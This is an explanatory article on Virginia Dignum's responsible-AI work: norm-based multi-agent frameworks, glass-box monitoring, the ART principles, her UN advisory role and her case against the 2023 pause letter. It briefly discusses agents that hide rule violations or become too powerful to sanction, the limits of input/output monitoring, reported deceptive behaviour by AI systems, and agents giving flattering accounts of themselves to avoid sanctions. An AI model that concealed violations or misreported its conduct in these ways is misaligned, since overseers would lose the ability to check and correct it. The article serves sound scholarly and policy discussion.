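# Virginia Dignum on responsible AI and the existential-risk debate

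## Virginia Dignum's career, early research and advisory work

Virginia Dignum (born 1964) is a Portuguese-Dutch computer scientist and professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden. She uses "responsible AI" to mean developing and using AI so that identifiable people and organisations answer for its effects. She sat on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023 and 2024, and she criticises the view that the greatest danger from AI is future systems escaping human control.

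That danger is a form of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Researchers who take it seriously expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. They then expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across that range. They worry most about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend, because a very capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction. Dignum thinks this view treats AI as an actor in its own right and draws attention away from the people who build and sell it. She emphasises AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and oversight that steer how people build and use AI. For that reason, she criticised the March 2023 open letter calling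 for a six-month pause in training the largest systems.

In the branch of computer science in which Dignum trained, an agent is a program that acts on its own towards goals, often among other agents. A norm is a rule stating what an agent must, may or must not do, in a form that someone can write down and check. Her doctoral research dealt with setting norms for agents whose programming the designer cannot see, and she returned to this problem in her later writing on AI policy.

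### Career

Dignum told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, in July 2026 that she grew up in Portugal as the eldest of five children and took her first degree, in applied mathematics, in Lisbon. In her first job, in 1986, she developed an AI system that helped plan subsidised housing in the city. The system once proposed a house for a family when other people already lived there. She recalled in *Leading the way for ethical AI*, a profile by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, one of her funders, that this taught her how much such a system depends on reliable data.

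She moved to the Netherlands in 1987, took a second master's degree, this time in AI, and then taught and wrote software in Swaziland (now Eswatini). According to the World Economic Forum's *Virginia Dignum*, she worked in consultancy and system development for more than twelve years before her doctorate, much of that time on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules in a specialist field. Utrecht University awarded her the doctorate in January 2004 for her thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction*. She became an associate professor at Delft University of Technology and by 2019 had moved to Umeå. Her husband Frank Dignum, also a professor of AI there, co-supervised the thesis and has co-written much of her technical work.

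In November 2026 her Umeå University staff page, *Virginia Dignum*, listed her as professor, as director of the AI Policy Lab, which studies how policy can manage AI's effects on society, and as senior adviser to the Wallenberg Foundations. The page also listed her UN membership as current, although that body's term ended in 2024. As of 2025 she chaired the Technology Policy Council of the ACM, an international society of computer scientists, and co-chaired an AI ethics initiative at the IEEE, the engineers' association. TU Wien's *Virginia Dignum* lists both posts, along with an OECD expert group. A 2025 biography from the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, adds membership of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum. Earlier she led UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, helped found ALLAI, the Dutch AI Alliance, and was scientific director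 of WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on AI in the humanities and social sciences.

### The OperA framework

Around 2000, many designers of multi-agent systems programmed each agent's beliefs and goals and let the group's behaviour emerge. Dignum was then working at both Utrecht and the Dutch insurer Achmea. A business cannot work that way because it needs stable aims and some predictability, whichever programs take part. In an open system, different parties also write the agents, so the designer cannot rely on their internal workings. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) therefore proposed specifying the organisation and treating every agent as a black box. *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer) presented the model under the name OperA.

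The designer begins with an organisational model, written before any agents join. Formally, it is a tuple OM = (R, CF, I, N), where R is the set of roles, CF the shared language for communication, I the scenes in which roles interact, and N the norms. The 2002 paper uses the example of a small marketplace with sellers, buyers, a registrar who keeps track of the participants, and a market master who introduces sellers to buyers. The registrar and market master keep order and do not trade, and trusted agents usually fill such roles. The scenes run from registration through negotiation to settlement. For each scene, the designer sets "landmarks", conditions that the interaction has to meet. The more landmarks there are, the less an agent can decide for itself. Norms are written in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. For example, OBL(buyer, pay-goods(Prod, Price, Seller), settle-trade)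 means that the buyer must pay the seller the price of the product in the settlement scene.

The social model, SM = (OM, A, M), introduces actual agents. A is a set of agents and M is a set of social contracts that assign them to roles. Like an employment contract, a social contract has a period, conditions and sanctions. The interaction model, IM = (SM, IC), adds interaction contracts, in which agents agree with each other how to carry out a scene. Contracts oblige agents to achieve the results the organisation demands but leave them free to work out how.

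The logic behind the contracts refers only to what an observer could see. O<sub>a</sub>φ means that agent *a* has an obligation to see to it that φ holds, and viol(*a*, φ) means that *a* has violated it. Such an obligation marks some states as preferable to others but does not prevent the agent from ending up in a bad one. A sanction is a further obligation, and fulfilling it clears the violation.

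Suppose seller S agrees to sell buyer B a bicycle for €500. S has two days to deliver it, and B then has one day to pay. If S does not deliver, the exchange lapses. If S delivers but B misses the deadline, B is in violation and must pay €510 to remedy it. But B might keep the bicycle and never pay. The contract has no clause for this, and Dignum and colleagues leave it to the norms of the marketplace, which might provide for B's expulsion. Two parties who distrust each other can also exchange the bicycle and the money through a third party they both trust. None of this requires anyone to know how B's program works or why it withheld the money.

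The scheme works only if someone notices the violation and B cannot ignore the penalty. According to the 2002 paper, real agents may depart from the designer's intentions, and the designer has only norms, rules and sanctions to hold them to those intentions. Those may well be enough for a market of trading programs. Researchers who worry about existential risk are concerned with an agent that hides its violations or has grown too powerful for anyone to expel, and OperA gives the designer no further tool against it.

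### From organisations to AI systems

In *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), Dignum and three others at Umeå applied the black-box idea to AI systems of every kind, including neural networks. They observed that the decisions of people and companies are often opaque too, and that societies cope through audits, contracts and monitoring. They proposed the same for AI. People first spell out what a value means in a given setting, in statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C", and translate it into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. Then they monitor both.

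Their example is a system that advises a bank on mortgages. For the customer, privacy might mean revealing only the personal information that the tax agency already holds, which would require staff to enter no other data. Fairness is harder to check, because although it is easy to see whether one applicant with a modest request received a loan, finding out whether all similar applicants received the same treatment takes data on many people over time. The authors add that a coarse set of norms will block acceptable behaviour, while a very fine one may stop the system from adapting. Monitoring of this sort also catches only the harms that somebody thought to write down.

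This is why Dignum tends to look for safety in the rules and institutions around a system. Alignment researchers mostly want to know what a system is trying to do. Designers in the tradition she comes from assume that nobody will find that out, and ask what commitments the system has, who checks that it keeps them and what happens if it breaks them.

She and her husband have since applied this to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe an agent that has to make an appointment with a certain person, finds that person unavailable, and books someone else who is free. In a group of agents, others may act on the mistake long before the user notices. They propose putting a conventional agent with explicit goals in charge, letting the language model handle the details of a task, and having the conventional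 agent check the result. They concede that their own field's traditional agents were controllable but limited, and often lacked the flexibility of current systems. Some of their complaints, such as fragility on long tasks, have dated quickly. Their argument about guarantees does not depend on that complaint, because an engineer still has nothing to verify in a system that only usually does the right thing.

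Sceptics about AGI are not the only people who use this approach. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for AGI safety, explicitly builds on two decades of research into norms and organisations for agents. It adopts the principle from that research that institutional structures should work regardless of how any individual agent is built.

### The ASSOCC simulation

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Dignums used agents to represent people in a simulation called ASSOCC (Agent-based Social Simulation for the COVID-19 Crisis), which fourteen researchers developed. *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2020) starts from a gap in standard epidemic models, which move people between groups such as "exposed" and "infected" at set probabilities. These models represent a school closure as a lower chance of infection,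 but they don't capture the effect if the children then spend their days with their grandparents.

ASSOCC is a simulated town of 300 to 2,500 agents, with homes, shops, schools, workplaces and hospitals. Each agent has five needs: safety, belonging, self-esteem, autonomy and survival. Each need drains over time, like a tank, and suitable activities refill it. Agents tend to choose activities that serve an important need that has run low. Obeying the rules counts towards safety, so most agents comply with a lockdown, but an agent whose autonomy has run very low may break it.

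In one test, the researchers closed schools as soon as one person was infected, and one adult in each affected household worked from home. Across 40 runs with about 330 agents, infections peaked around the tenth day whether or not the schools closed, at roughly 210 in one condition and 215 in the other. Deaths came to 80 and 78, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The agents' recorded activities suggested why. After a week at home they were short of company, and at the weekend they went to the shops, where they mixed with people from outside their usual circle.

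Dignum and colleagues wrote that closing schools only increased the spread. Five infections among 330 agents are weak evidence for that. A safer conclusion is that, in this model, closing schools brought no visible benefit without other restrictions. Nearly a quarter of the simulated town also died, far above the real toll of the disease, so the figures are not a forecast, and the team did not present them as one. They wanted decision makers to compare the consequences of different policies and choose for themselves, so that politicians could not "just blame the model". The weekend shoppers are also a warning for anyone who hopes to govern AI by rules, because the people and companies under a rule will adapt to it.

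### The European and UN advisory bodies

The European Commission named Dignum to its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people, in 2018. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Trustworthy AI, in its definition, is lawful, ethical and robust, and the group set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
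- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Transparency and accountability are also among Dignum's ART principles (accountability, responsibility and transparency), but the guidelines were the group's text and were not binding. In the same year, Aler Tubella, Dignum and colleagues complained that ethics statements from public bodies, including the EU, often did not explain precisely how to put a value into practice.

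The UN body was broader, with 39 members from 33 countries, and had a twelve-month term from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. On her appointment, Dignum said in Umeå University's *Virgina Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023) that she wanted a "networked approach" that would build on existing regional work, and a balanced debate "without fear mongering or down-playing of opportunities and challenges".

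The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out on 19 September 2024. The members had compared seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 countries to none. They made seven recommendations:

- an independent international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year
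- an exchange for AI standards
- a network of centres to develop skills and capacity
- a global fund for countries that lack computing power, data or models
- a global framework for AI training data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI took no side on existential risk. Its members wrote that they had met people who feared extinction, but that they themselves did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely. They chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks, but added that if the risks became more acute, AI might require institutions with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. The near-term focus and the "networked" design both fit what Dignum had said a year earlier, but the report is a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full, so it cannot count as a statement of her views.

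The UN General Assembly has since created both the panel and the dialogue, in 2025, though the dialogue meets once a year instead of twice. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found little common ground in the speeches. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their statement. Speakers also said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

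The scientific panel has moved closer to the concerns that the Advisory Body set aside. When it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on catastrophic risk, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as adding that science cannot at present guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Dignum, by contrast, told the Carnegie Council that summer that the most urgent questions are who benefits from the technology and who has access to it. She said these questions need global answers and that the race between companies is leaving international organisations behind. Governments will next meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's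 *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs have to get them to agree on priorities for AI governance before the UN reviews its digital policy that September.

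## Why responsibility for AI stays with people

Dignum's advice to governments rests on an argument about who answers for what a machine does. Dignum (2019), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, set it out for undergraduates and readers without technical training. It has three steps:

1. AI systems are artefacts, things that people make for a purpose.
2. An artefact cannot be a responsible actor, in morals or in law.
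3. Responsibility for what an AI system does therefore lies with the people who design, deploy, regulate and use it.

Dignum defines AI as artefacts that perceive their environment and take the actions most likely to achieve some goal. She therefore accepts that these systems act, and she also accepts that their makers cannot always anticipate what they will do. She compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie. A recipe cannot make a pie by itself, and the result depends just as much on the baker and the choice of apples. Similarly, people choose an AI system's training data, decide how to test the system and put it to use. An agent that works alone for hours is less like a recipe than the systems of 2019 were, but people still make those choices.

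Dignum argues that an artefact cannot be responsible because no artefact, "however advanced and sophisticated", is autonomous in the original philosophical sense, and so none can have the moral standing of a human being. Yorke-Smith (2020), a computer scientist at Delft, quotes this passage from a later chapter in his review of her book. Roughly, an autonomous being in this sense chooses its own ends, while a machine gets its purpose from somebody else. This is plausible for existing systems. But "however advanced" also covers systems that nobody has built yet, and Dignum's definition gives no reason why they could never choose their own ends.

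### Legal personhood

The European Parliament argued in 2017 for some type of legal personhood for AI systems. That June, in *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) treated the question as open and mentioned work on formal definitions that might help explore it. Two years later she rejected the idea, writing that such proposals owe more to science fiction than to science. She added that AI systems operate on behalf of people and companies, which are already legal persons in many countries, and that this is enough to deal with the legal issues.

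Her point about existing legal persons is the better argument. People also create companies for a purpose, and the law holds companies responsible, so being an artefact cannot by itself rule out legal responsibility. The practical objection to personhood is that it would let a system's owner shift blame to the system. Air Canada tried this when it claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The claim failed, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The ART Principles*, a set of teaching slides on Dignum's framework. The airline had to answer for the chatbot's information just as it would for information on an ordinary web page.

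### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum's ART principles are meant to turn this general claim into requirements. She first defined them in *Responsible Autonomy* and revised them three months later. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017) is a journal paper that shares its main title with the book.

| Principle | Dignum, June 2017 | Dignum, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
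| Accountability | Being answerable, blameworthy or liable for a decision | Explaining and justifying decisions to users and others whom the system deals with |
| Responsibility | Being in charge, or being the cause of a success or failure | The role of people themselves, and the system's ability to answer for its decisions and identify errors |
| Transparency | Openness of data, processes and results to inspection | Being able to describe, inspect and reproduce how the system decides and learns, and how people govern its data |

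Transparency hardly changed, but accountability and responsibility did. In June, answering for a decision was part of accountability, but by September it was part of responsibility. Both papers also leave some responsibility with the machine. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum wrote that a learning algorithm could be responsible without being accountable, because it caused the outcome but could not explain it. In the book, responsibility "can never lie with the AI system". Dignum had partly changed her mind and partly changed what she meant by responsibility. A faulty brake is responsible for a crash in the sense of having caused it, but nobody expects the brake to answer for it. The book keeps the chain of responsibility from 2017, which links a system's behaviour to its users, owners, manufacturers and developers.

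The book's example of a refused mortgage helps distinguish the principles. If a bank's AI system turns down an application, transparency requires the bank to keep the data and the version of the model it used, so that an inspector can reproduce the refusal. Accountability requires the bank to give the applicant a reason based on the actual decision process. Responsibility requires the bank to know who chose the model, who supplied the data, and which employee accepted the result.

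A bank can meet one of these requirements and fail another. It might publish its whole model without telling the applicant why it turned them down, or explain the refusal clearly when nobody on the staff has the power to reverse it.

The applicant may also want to contest the decision, perhaps because the bank recorded the wrong income. This takes all three principles, because the applicant needs a reason to dispute, a record to check it against, and a person with authority to change the outcome. But none of Dignum's 2017 definitions requires the bank to reconsider. The Edinburgh slides put contesting and appealing under transparency, and only as something people should know how to do in the public sector. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) gives a fuller account, drawing on research into public administration. In that research, accountability has three phases: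 someone gives an account, the other party questions it, and that party then reaches a judgement. The judgement can lead to compensation, a sanction, a change that prevents a repeat, or correction of the error, which is usually what a refused applicant wants.

### Four ways to settle a machine's moral decision

In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum also asks who should decide when a machine faces a moral choice. Her example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to the track, and a lever would send it onto another track, where it would kill one. She also has more realistic cases in mind, such as a machine with enough medicine for only one of two patients. She describes four mechanisms for making the decision: human control, regulation, an artificial moral agent, and chance. She applies only ethical theories to the trolley problem, but the four mechanisms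 are easy enough to apply to it too.

Under human control, the system alerts an operator, who decides whether to pull the lever. Accountability and responsibility pass to the operator. Dignum notes that this works only if the operator understands the situation by the time they have to step in. An operator who gets two seconds' warning is responsible for the outcome but has little control over it.

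Regulation means designing the environment so that dilemmas like the trolley problem never come up. Dignum's example is a smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. Similarly, a railway might stop every trolley automatically when a sensor detects someone on the line. Institutions do the moral reasoning in advance and are responsible for it. Regulation can't resolve a dilemma that has already arisen, but societies deal with most dangerous machinery this way.

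An artificial moral agent weighs its options itself and explains its choice in moral terms. That choice depends on the ethical theory its designers gave it. In the trolley problem, a consequentialist machine, which judges actions by their results, pulls the lever to save the most lives. Under the human rights approach that Dignum describes, nobody may decide over another person's life, so the machine does not pull the lever. A machine modelled on virtue ethics doesn't pull it either, because a virtuous person would not deliberately do harm. The choice also depends on how the machine ranks values. A self-driving car that puts pleasure first will tend to protect its passenger, while one that puts benevolence first may protect pedestrians.

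The last mechanism is to choose at random. Dignum suggests that if it is wrong to choose between two wrongs, not making a deliberate choice might be an elegant solution. With a fair coin, three people die on average, compared with one if the machine always pulls the lever. She thought that nobody could be accountable or responsible for a random result. That cannot be right by the argument of her later book, because somebody decided that the machine should choose at random.

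The same goes for the artificial moral agent. In 2017 Dignum assigned its accountability and responsibility to the system because it deliberates and explains. But people chose the moral theory and ranked the values. The public may see it differently. Dignum cites an experiment by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people expect a robot to act in such a dilemma, and blame it more for failing to act and less for acting. If people readily blame the robot, its makers may easily escape notice.

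### Checking a decision without opening the model

A bank may be unable to explain a refusal because nobody can follow how its neural network works, or unwilling because an explanation would reveal trade secrets or private data. The glass-box method avoids both problems by turning values into norms, and norms into checks on a system's inputs and outputs. Each check stays linked to the norm it serves, so anyone can trace why it is there.

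Aler Tubella and colleagues find three meanings of fairness in a mortgage decision. Fairness between the bank and the customer might mean granting any loan whose monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. Fairness between customers might mean giving the same answer to people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000. Fairness over time means the bank does not change its policy drastically without warning.

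Suppose a customer expects to earn $3,000 a month and asks for a mortgage that costs $840 a month, or 28% of that income. If the system refuses, it has broken the 30% norm, and a checker can prove this from the income, the payment and the refusal. The conclusion would be the same whether the system was a neural network or a set of hand-written rules. The norm does not forbid loans with payments above 30% of income, so the bank can still lend to a rich customer who would pay 40%.

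Fairness between customers first requires someone to decide who counts as similar, and Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that this decision can introduce bias. If the bank looks at expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours permanent staff over temporary workers. Simple limits can also fail when circumstances change. If interest is capped at one and a half times the central bank's rate and that rate falls to zero, the bank would have to lend without interest.

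Monitoring of this kind can show that a system followed a stated rule in the cases observed, but not why it decided as it did, how it will treat an application unlike earlier ones, or whether the rule was a good interpretation of fairness. Because the rule is written down, an applicant can contest it without understanding the network, for example by arguing that 30% is the wrong threshold.

### Ethics by design, relations and alignment

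The idea of a machine that reasons about right and wrong belongs to a programme called "ethics by design". *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) described it as giving agents the ability to reason about the ethical side of their decisions, along with methods to guarantee that they stay within moral bounds. The paper's subtitle asked whether the programme was a "necessity or curse". Four years later Dignum had grown more sceptical. In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she wrote that the phrase sounds "technosolutionist", as if modelling ethics formally would solve the problem and make the system ethical. She now held that the people and institutions around an AI system, rather than the system itself, need to be ethical and responsible.

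*Relational Artificial Intelligence* is a position paper, with no experiment or working system. In it, Dignum criticizes AI researchers for usually modeling intelligence as a single reasoner pursuing its own goals as efficiently as possible. She looks for an alternative in Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are who they are through their connections with others, and in feminist ethics of care, in which the right action depends on the time, place and people involved. Her argument does not depend on her description of AI as a technology for "simple, lesser" tasks, which is badly out of date.

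In the mortgage case, the glass box tests whether a refusal broke a rule. Taking the relational view, Dignum would also ask who decided to automate lending, whose past decisions the training data preserve, and who gains or loses power as a result. These are good questions, but the paper offers less help in answering them. She borrows from medical ethics the idea that breaking an ethical principle can be justified if doing so is more likely to strengthen communal relationships. A bank could abuse such a rule against an unpopular applicant. Dignum replies that in Ubuntu nobody's rights are greater than anyone else's and that the community should hear everyone. Her reply is a reason to keep a firm right of appeal alongside the relational view.

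This is also why she calls AI multidisciplinary, or in the book "transdisciplinary". Engineers can build a lending system, but they have no special knowledge of what fairness means, what the law requires, or how a refusal affects a family. She writes that AI is "too important to be left to the technocrats alone", and she wants social scientists, lawyers, economists, cognitive scientists and humanities scholars to take part in its design.

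Dignum does not oppose alignment, and she uses the word often. In the book she twice quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really desire, and then asks who "we" are. In her 2022 keynote, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, she said that aligning a system's goals with human values takes social and legal work as well as technical work, and that designers must record whose values they collected and how they ranked them. Alignment researchers tend to start with the engineering problem of making a system pursue values, which would remain even if everyone agreed on them. Dignum knew of this problem, since in September 2017 she cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that adaptive systems may fulfil their programmed goals in perverse ways. Her methods help most with choosing the values and writing them down.

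### When nobody could have foreseen the outcome

The three-step argument shows at most that the machine is not responsible. Perhaps nobody is, as when lightning burns down a house. To conclude that a person is responsible, Dignum needs a further premise, that someone is always responsible for what an artefact does. Philosophers have disputed this premise for twenty years.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that there is a growing "responsibility gap". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his case, the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Suppose the mortgage system learns to refuse people who change jobs often. The developer used a standard method, the data were accurate, the bank tested the system, and the regulator approved it. Each of them took reasonable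 care, and none foresaw the pattern. This is a version of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. An article on AIhub uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the wider situation in which AI systems can do more on their own than anyone can trace or remedy.

Dignum has a partial answer. She writes that chains of responsibility "are needed". She is asking institutions to create them, not claiming that they will already exist when an accident happens. A legislature can decide in advance who must investigate, repair and pay, whether or not anybody deserves blame. In the 2022 keynote she added that organisations answer for the decision to use AI. A bank that installs a system it cannot fully predict knows this when it installs it. That justifies making the bank pay for the job-changers' losses, but it does not show that anyone there did wrong, and Matthias may well be right about blame.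 Dignum can accept this because she cares more about learning from failures than about assigning blame. Whether people can keep control of what they build is a separate question.

Institutions would still need a standard of care. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a city that builds its storm drains to handle a flood expected once in twenty years. After a once-in-a-century flood, the city can defend itself by showing that other cities build to the same standard. Without a similar agreed practice for AI, a company could blame any failure on bad luck.

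The opposite danger is naming too many people. In the book, responsibility extends from developers and manufacturers to governments, educators, civil society and "all of us", which leaves a refused applicant with no particular person to complain to. Managers commonly use a planning tool that handles this better, in which several people may share responsibility for doing a piece of work but exactly one is accountable for it. Dignum admits that distributing responsibility correctly is not simple. Yorke-Smith regretted the lack of case studies and remarked that she did not give details of how to act in practice.

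In an early study, *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) looked at three Finnish healthcare projects in which nobody had assigned the responsibility. They interviewed eight people, starting from the ART principles in *Responsible Autonomy*. One team was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, another a speech-based tool to help diagnose memory illness, and the third an indoor navigation tool. None of the projects had a formal process for ethics.

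The developers felt accountable for secure data and error-free code, and had the means to deal with both. They could also think of ways their systems might harm people, but had no method for addressing them. Two of the teams used other companies' components as black boxes. The third understood its algorithms in depth and was the only one with a formal transparency requirement. The developers on the diagnostic project thought it was enough to leave responsibility to the user and stress that the system made no formal diagnosis. One developer on the marginalisation tool conceded that it might lead a school to take useless action, but added that "no one is going to die because of it".

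The eight interviews fit Dignum's view that good intentions achieve little unless somebody makes them a requirement, but they were about prototypes and cannot show how the industry behaved in 2019, let alone now. Vakkuri and colleagues also exposed a weakness in her framework. They found responsibility the least accurately defined of the three principles and had to supplement it with their own account.

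### Agents that give accounts

Cranefield and Oren propose that software agents should help hold one another to account. An agent would keep records of its decisions, explain them on request, answer follow-up questions, and sometimes demand explanations from other agents or people. They illustrate this with an imagined earthquake. A robot carrying supplies detours to let a rescue robot pass, runs into an obstacle missing from its map, and arrives hours late. The human operator questions both robots and learns that a rule let them rely on maps up to a day old. The operator cuts the limit to one hour and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones break down. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a maintenance technician about the change.

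Nobody has built this system, and Cranefield and Oren list basic open problems, including which records an agent should keep and what counts as an adequate account. But the proposal is compatible with Dignum's position and close to her September 2017 definition of accountability. Under the proposal, the robots supply explanations, and a person changes the rules and has to answer for changing them badly.

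Cranefield and Oren expect agents to work harder at tasks for which they might face sanctions, but an agent that tries to avoid sanctions also has a reason to give a flattering account of itself. They mention an old distinction between politicians, who defend their conduct with persuasive stories, and stewards of an estate, whose books an auditor can check. An agent's account of a refused mortgage should be as checkable as the steward's books, with the inputs and outputs stored where the agent cannot alter them and a named person at the bank required to read them.

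## Her case for governance instead of a pause

Dignum wants institutions to decide in advance who will be responsible for an AI system. In the spring of 2023, most of the public argument was about a different proposal, to pause training of the largest systems. In two texts that year, she and her colleagues opposed the pause. They argued that governments should regulate the AI that people already use, and that talk of machines escaping control hinders this.

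### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

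During those months, the laboratories and independent experts would agree on safety protocols for advanced AI, which outsiders would audit. The institute also wanted developers to work with policymakers on:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
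- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The fears in the letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute explained there that the pause would not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. It also wrote that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power were serious harms, and that work on present and future dangers was "not mutually exclusive".

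The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It proposes no pause or other policy. Dignum is not known to have commented on it publicly, and in her two texts of 2023 she responds to the pause letter.

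### The reply to the letter

*From fear to action* (Baum, Bryson and colleagues, 2023) replied to the letter on 18 May, twelve days before the extinction statement. Dignum coordinated the writing, but the idea was Ricardo Vinuesa's and all thirteen authors contributed equally, so the arguments belong to the group. They welcomed the discussion the letter had started and concluded, "What is needed is not a pause in development, but governance."

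They thought the biggest risk was that people would develop or use relatively weak AI systems irresponsibly, leading to violations of citizens' rights, mass manipulation, and the concentration of wealth and power. They also feared that people would trust chatbots too much, and they warned against using language models to write software, since an almost correct program can do more damage than an obviously wrong one. The software industry has largely disregarded that warning. But the article doesn't estimate how likely or how bad any of these outcomes is, so calling one of them the biggest is a judgement. Someone who sees even a small chance of extinction would need an argument that the chance is negligible.

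Baum and colleagues also pointed out that a halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would leave GPT-4 itself in use, along with programs such as AutoGPT that developers had built on existing models. The Future of Life Institute had said much the same. A pause alone would therefore not be enough, which is a reason to regulate existing systems as well, but not a reason to keep training larger ones.

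The article also lists existing efforts to govern AI: the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, the OECD's principles of the same year, UNESCO's 2021 agreement on AI ethics, the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", and several technical standards. The EU's AI Act was in its final stages, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty. The group wrote that many of these initiatives "far outstrip the needs mentioned in the Open Letter". That was too generous, because the guidelines, principles and blueprint were not binding, the standards were voluntary, and neither the Act nor the treaty was yet law.

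The remaining two premises are about how people talk about AI. The group argued that speculation about AI making humans obsolete "detracts from the very serious problems" that current AI is likely to cause. It also considered talk of inevitability harmful, because people who believe that technology develops by itself see little point in helping to govern it. The group accepted that rational debate about the long term, including hypothetical AGI, belongs in politics as long as people ground it in facts and science.

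Much of the article is about who owns AI. Baum and colleagues asked whether the public should own and control large language models, and they wanted companies to open generative models to researchers so that outsiders could assess the risks. They objected to leaving safety protocols to the laboratories, or to writing such protocols once and never revising them. They wrote that AI systems are products and need safeguards like any other product. This analogy partly supports the case for a pause. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and the letter similarly called for AI systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". But product law mostly restricts sales, while the letter's proposal would have stopped companies from developing the product.

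*Why We Shouldn’t Pause Research on AI, but Instead Prioritize Multidisciplinary Research* (Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues, 2023) was blunter. Its six authors wanted to deal with the actual impact of AI "rather than causing alarm about theoretical risks associated with superintelligence or AGI". They called for more work on governance and for research funding that brings the humanities and social sciences together with engineering. Their example of such an effort was WASP-HS, the Swedish programme that published their statement and that Dignum has directed. They therefore had an interest in the remedy they proposed, though it may still be a good one.

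### Testing the distraction argument

Both texts rely on the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on speculative future AI draws attention and effort away from present harms. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg, pointed out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that focusing on present harms could also draw attention away from future AI. He signed the pause letter and later debated Dignum, so he is a party to the dispute. He distinguishes AI safety, which is mainly about existential risk, from AI ethics, which is mainly about the effects of present systems.

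The distraction argument assumes that the total amount of AI coverage is fixed, or nearly so. Suppose newspapers print 10 articles a week about AI safety and 40 about AI ethics. If safety rises to 30 and the total stays at 50, ethics drops to 20. But alarm about AI may make editors more interested in the whole subject. If the total rises to 80 instead, ethics rises to 50.

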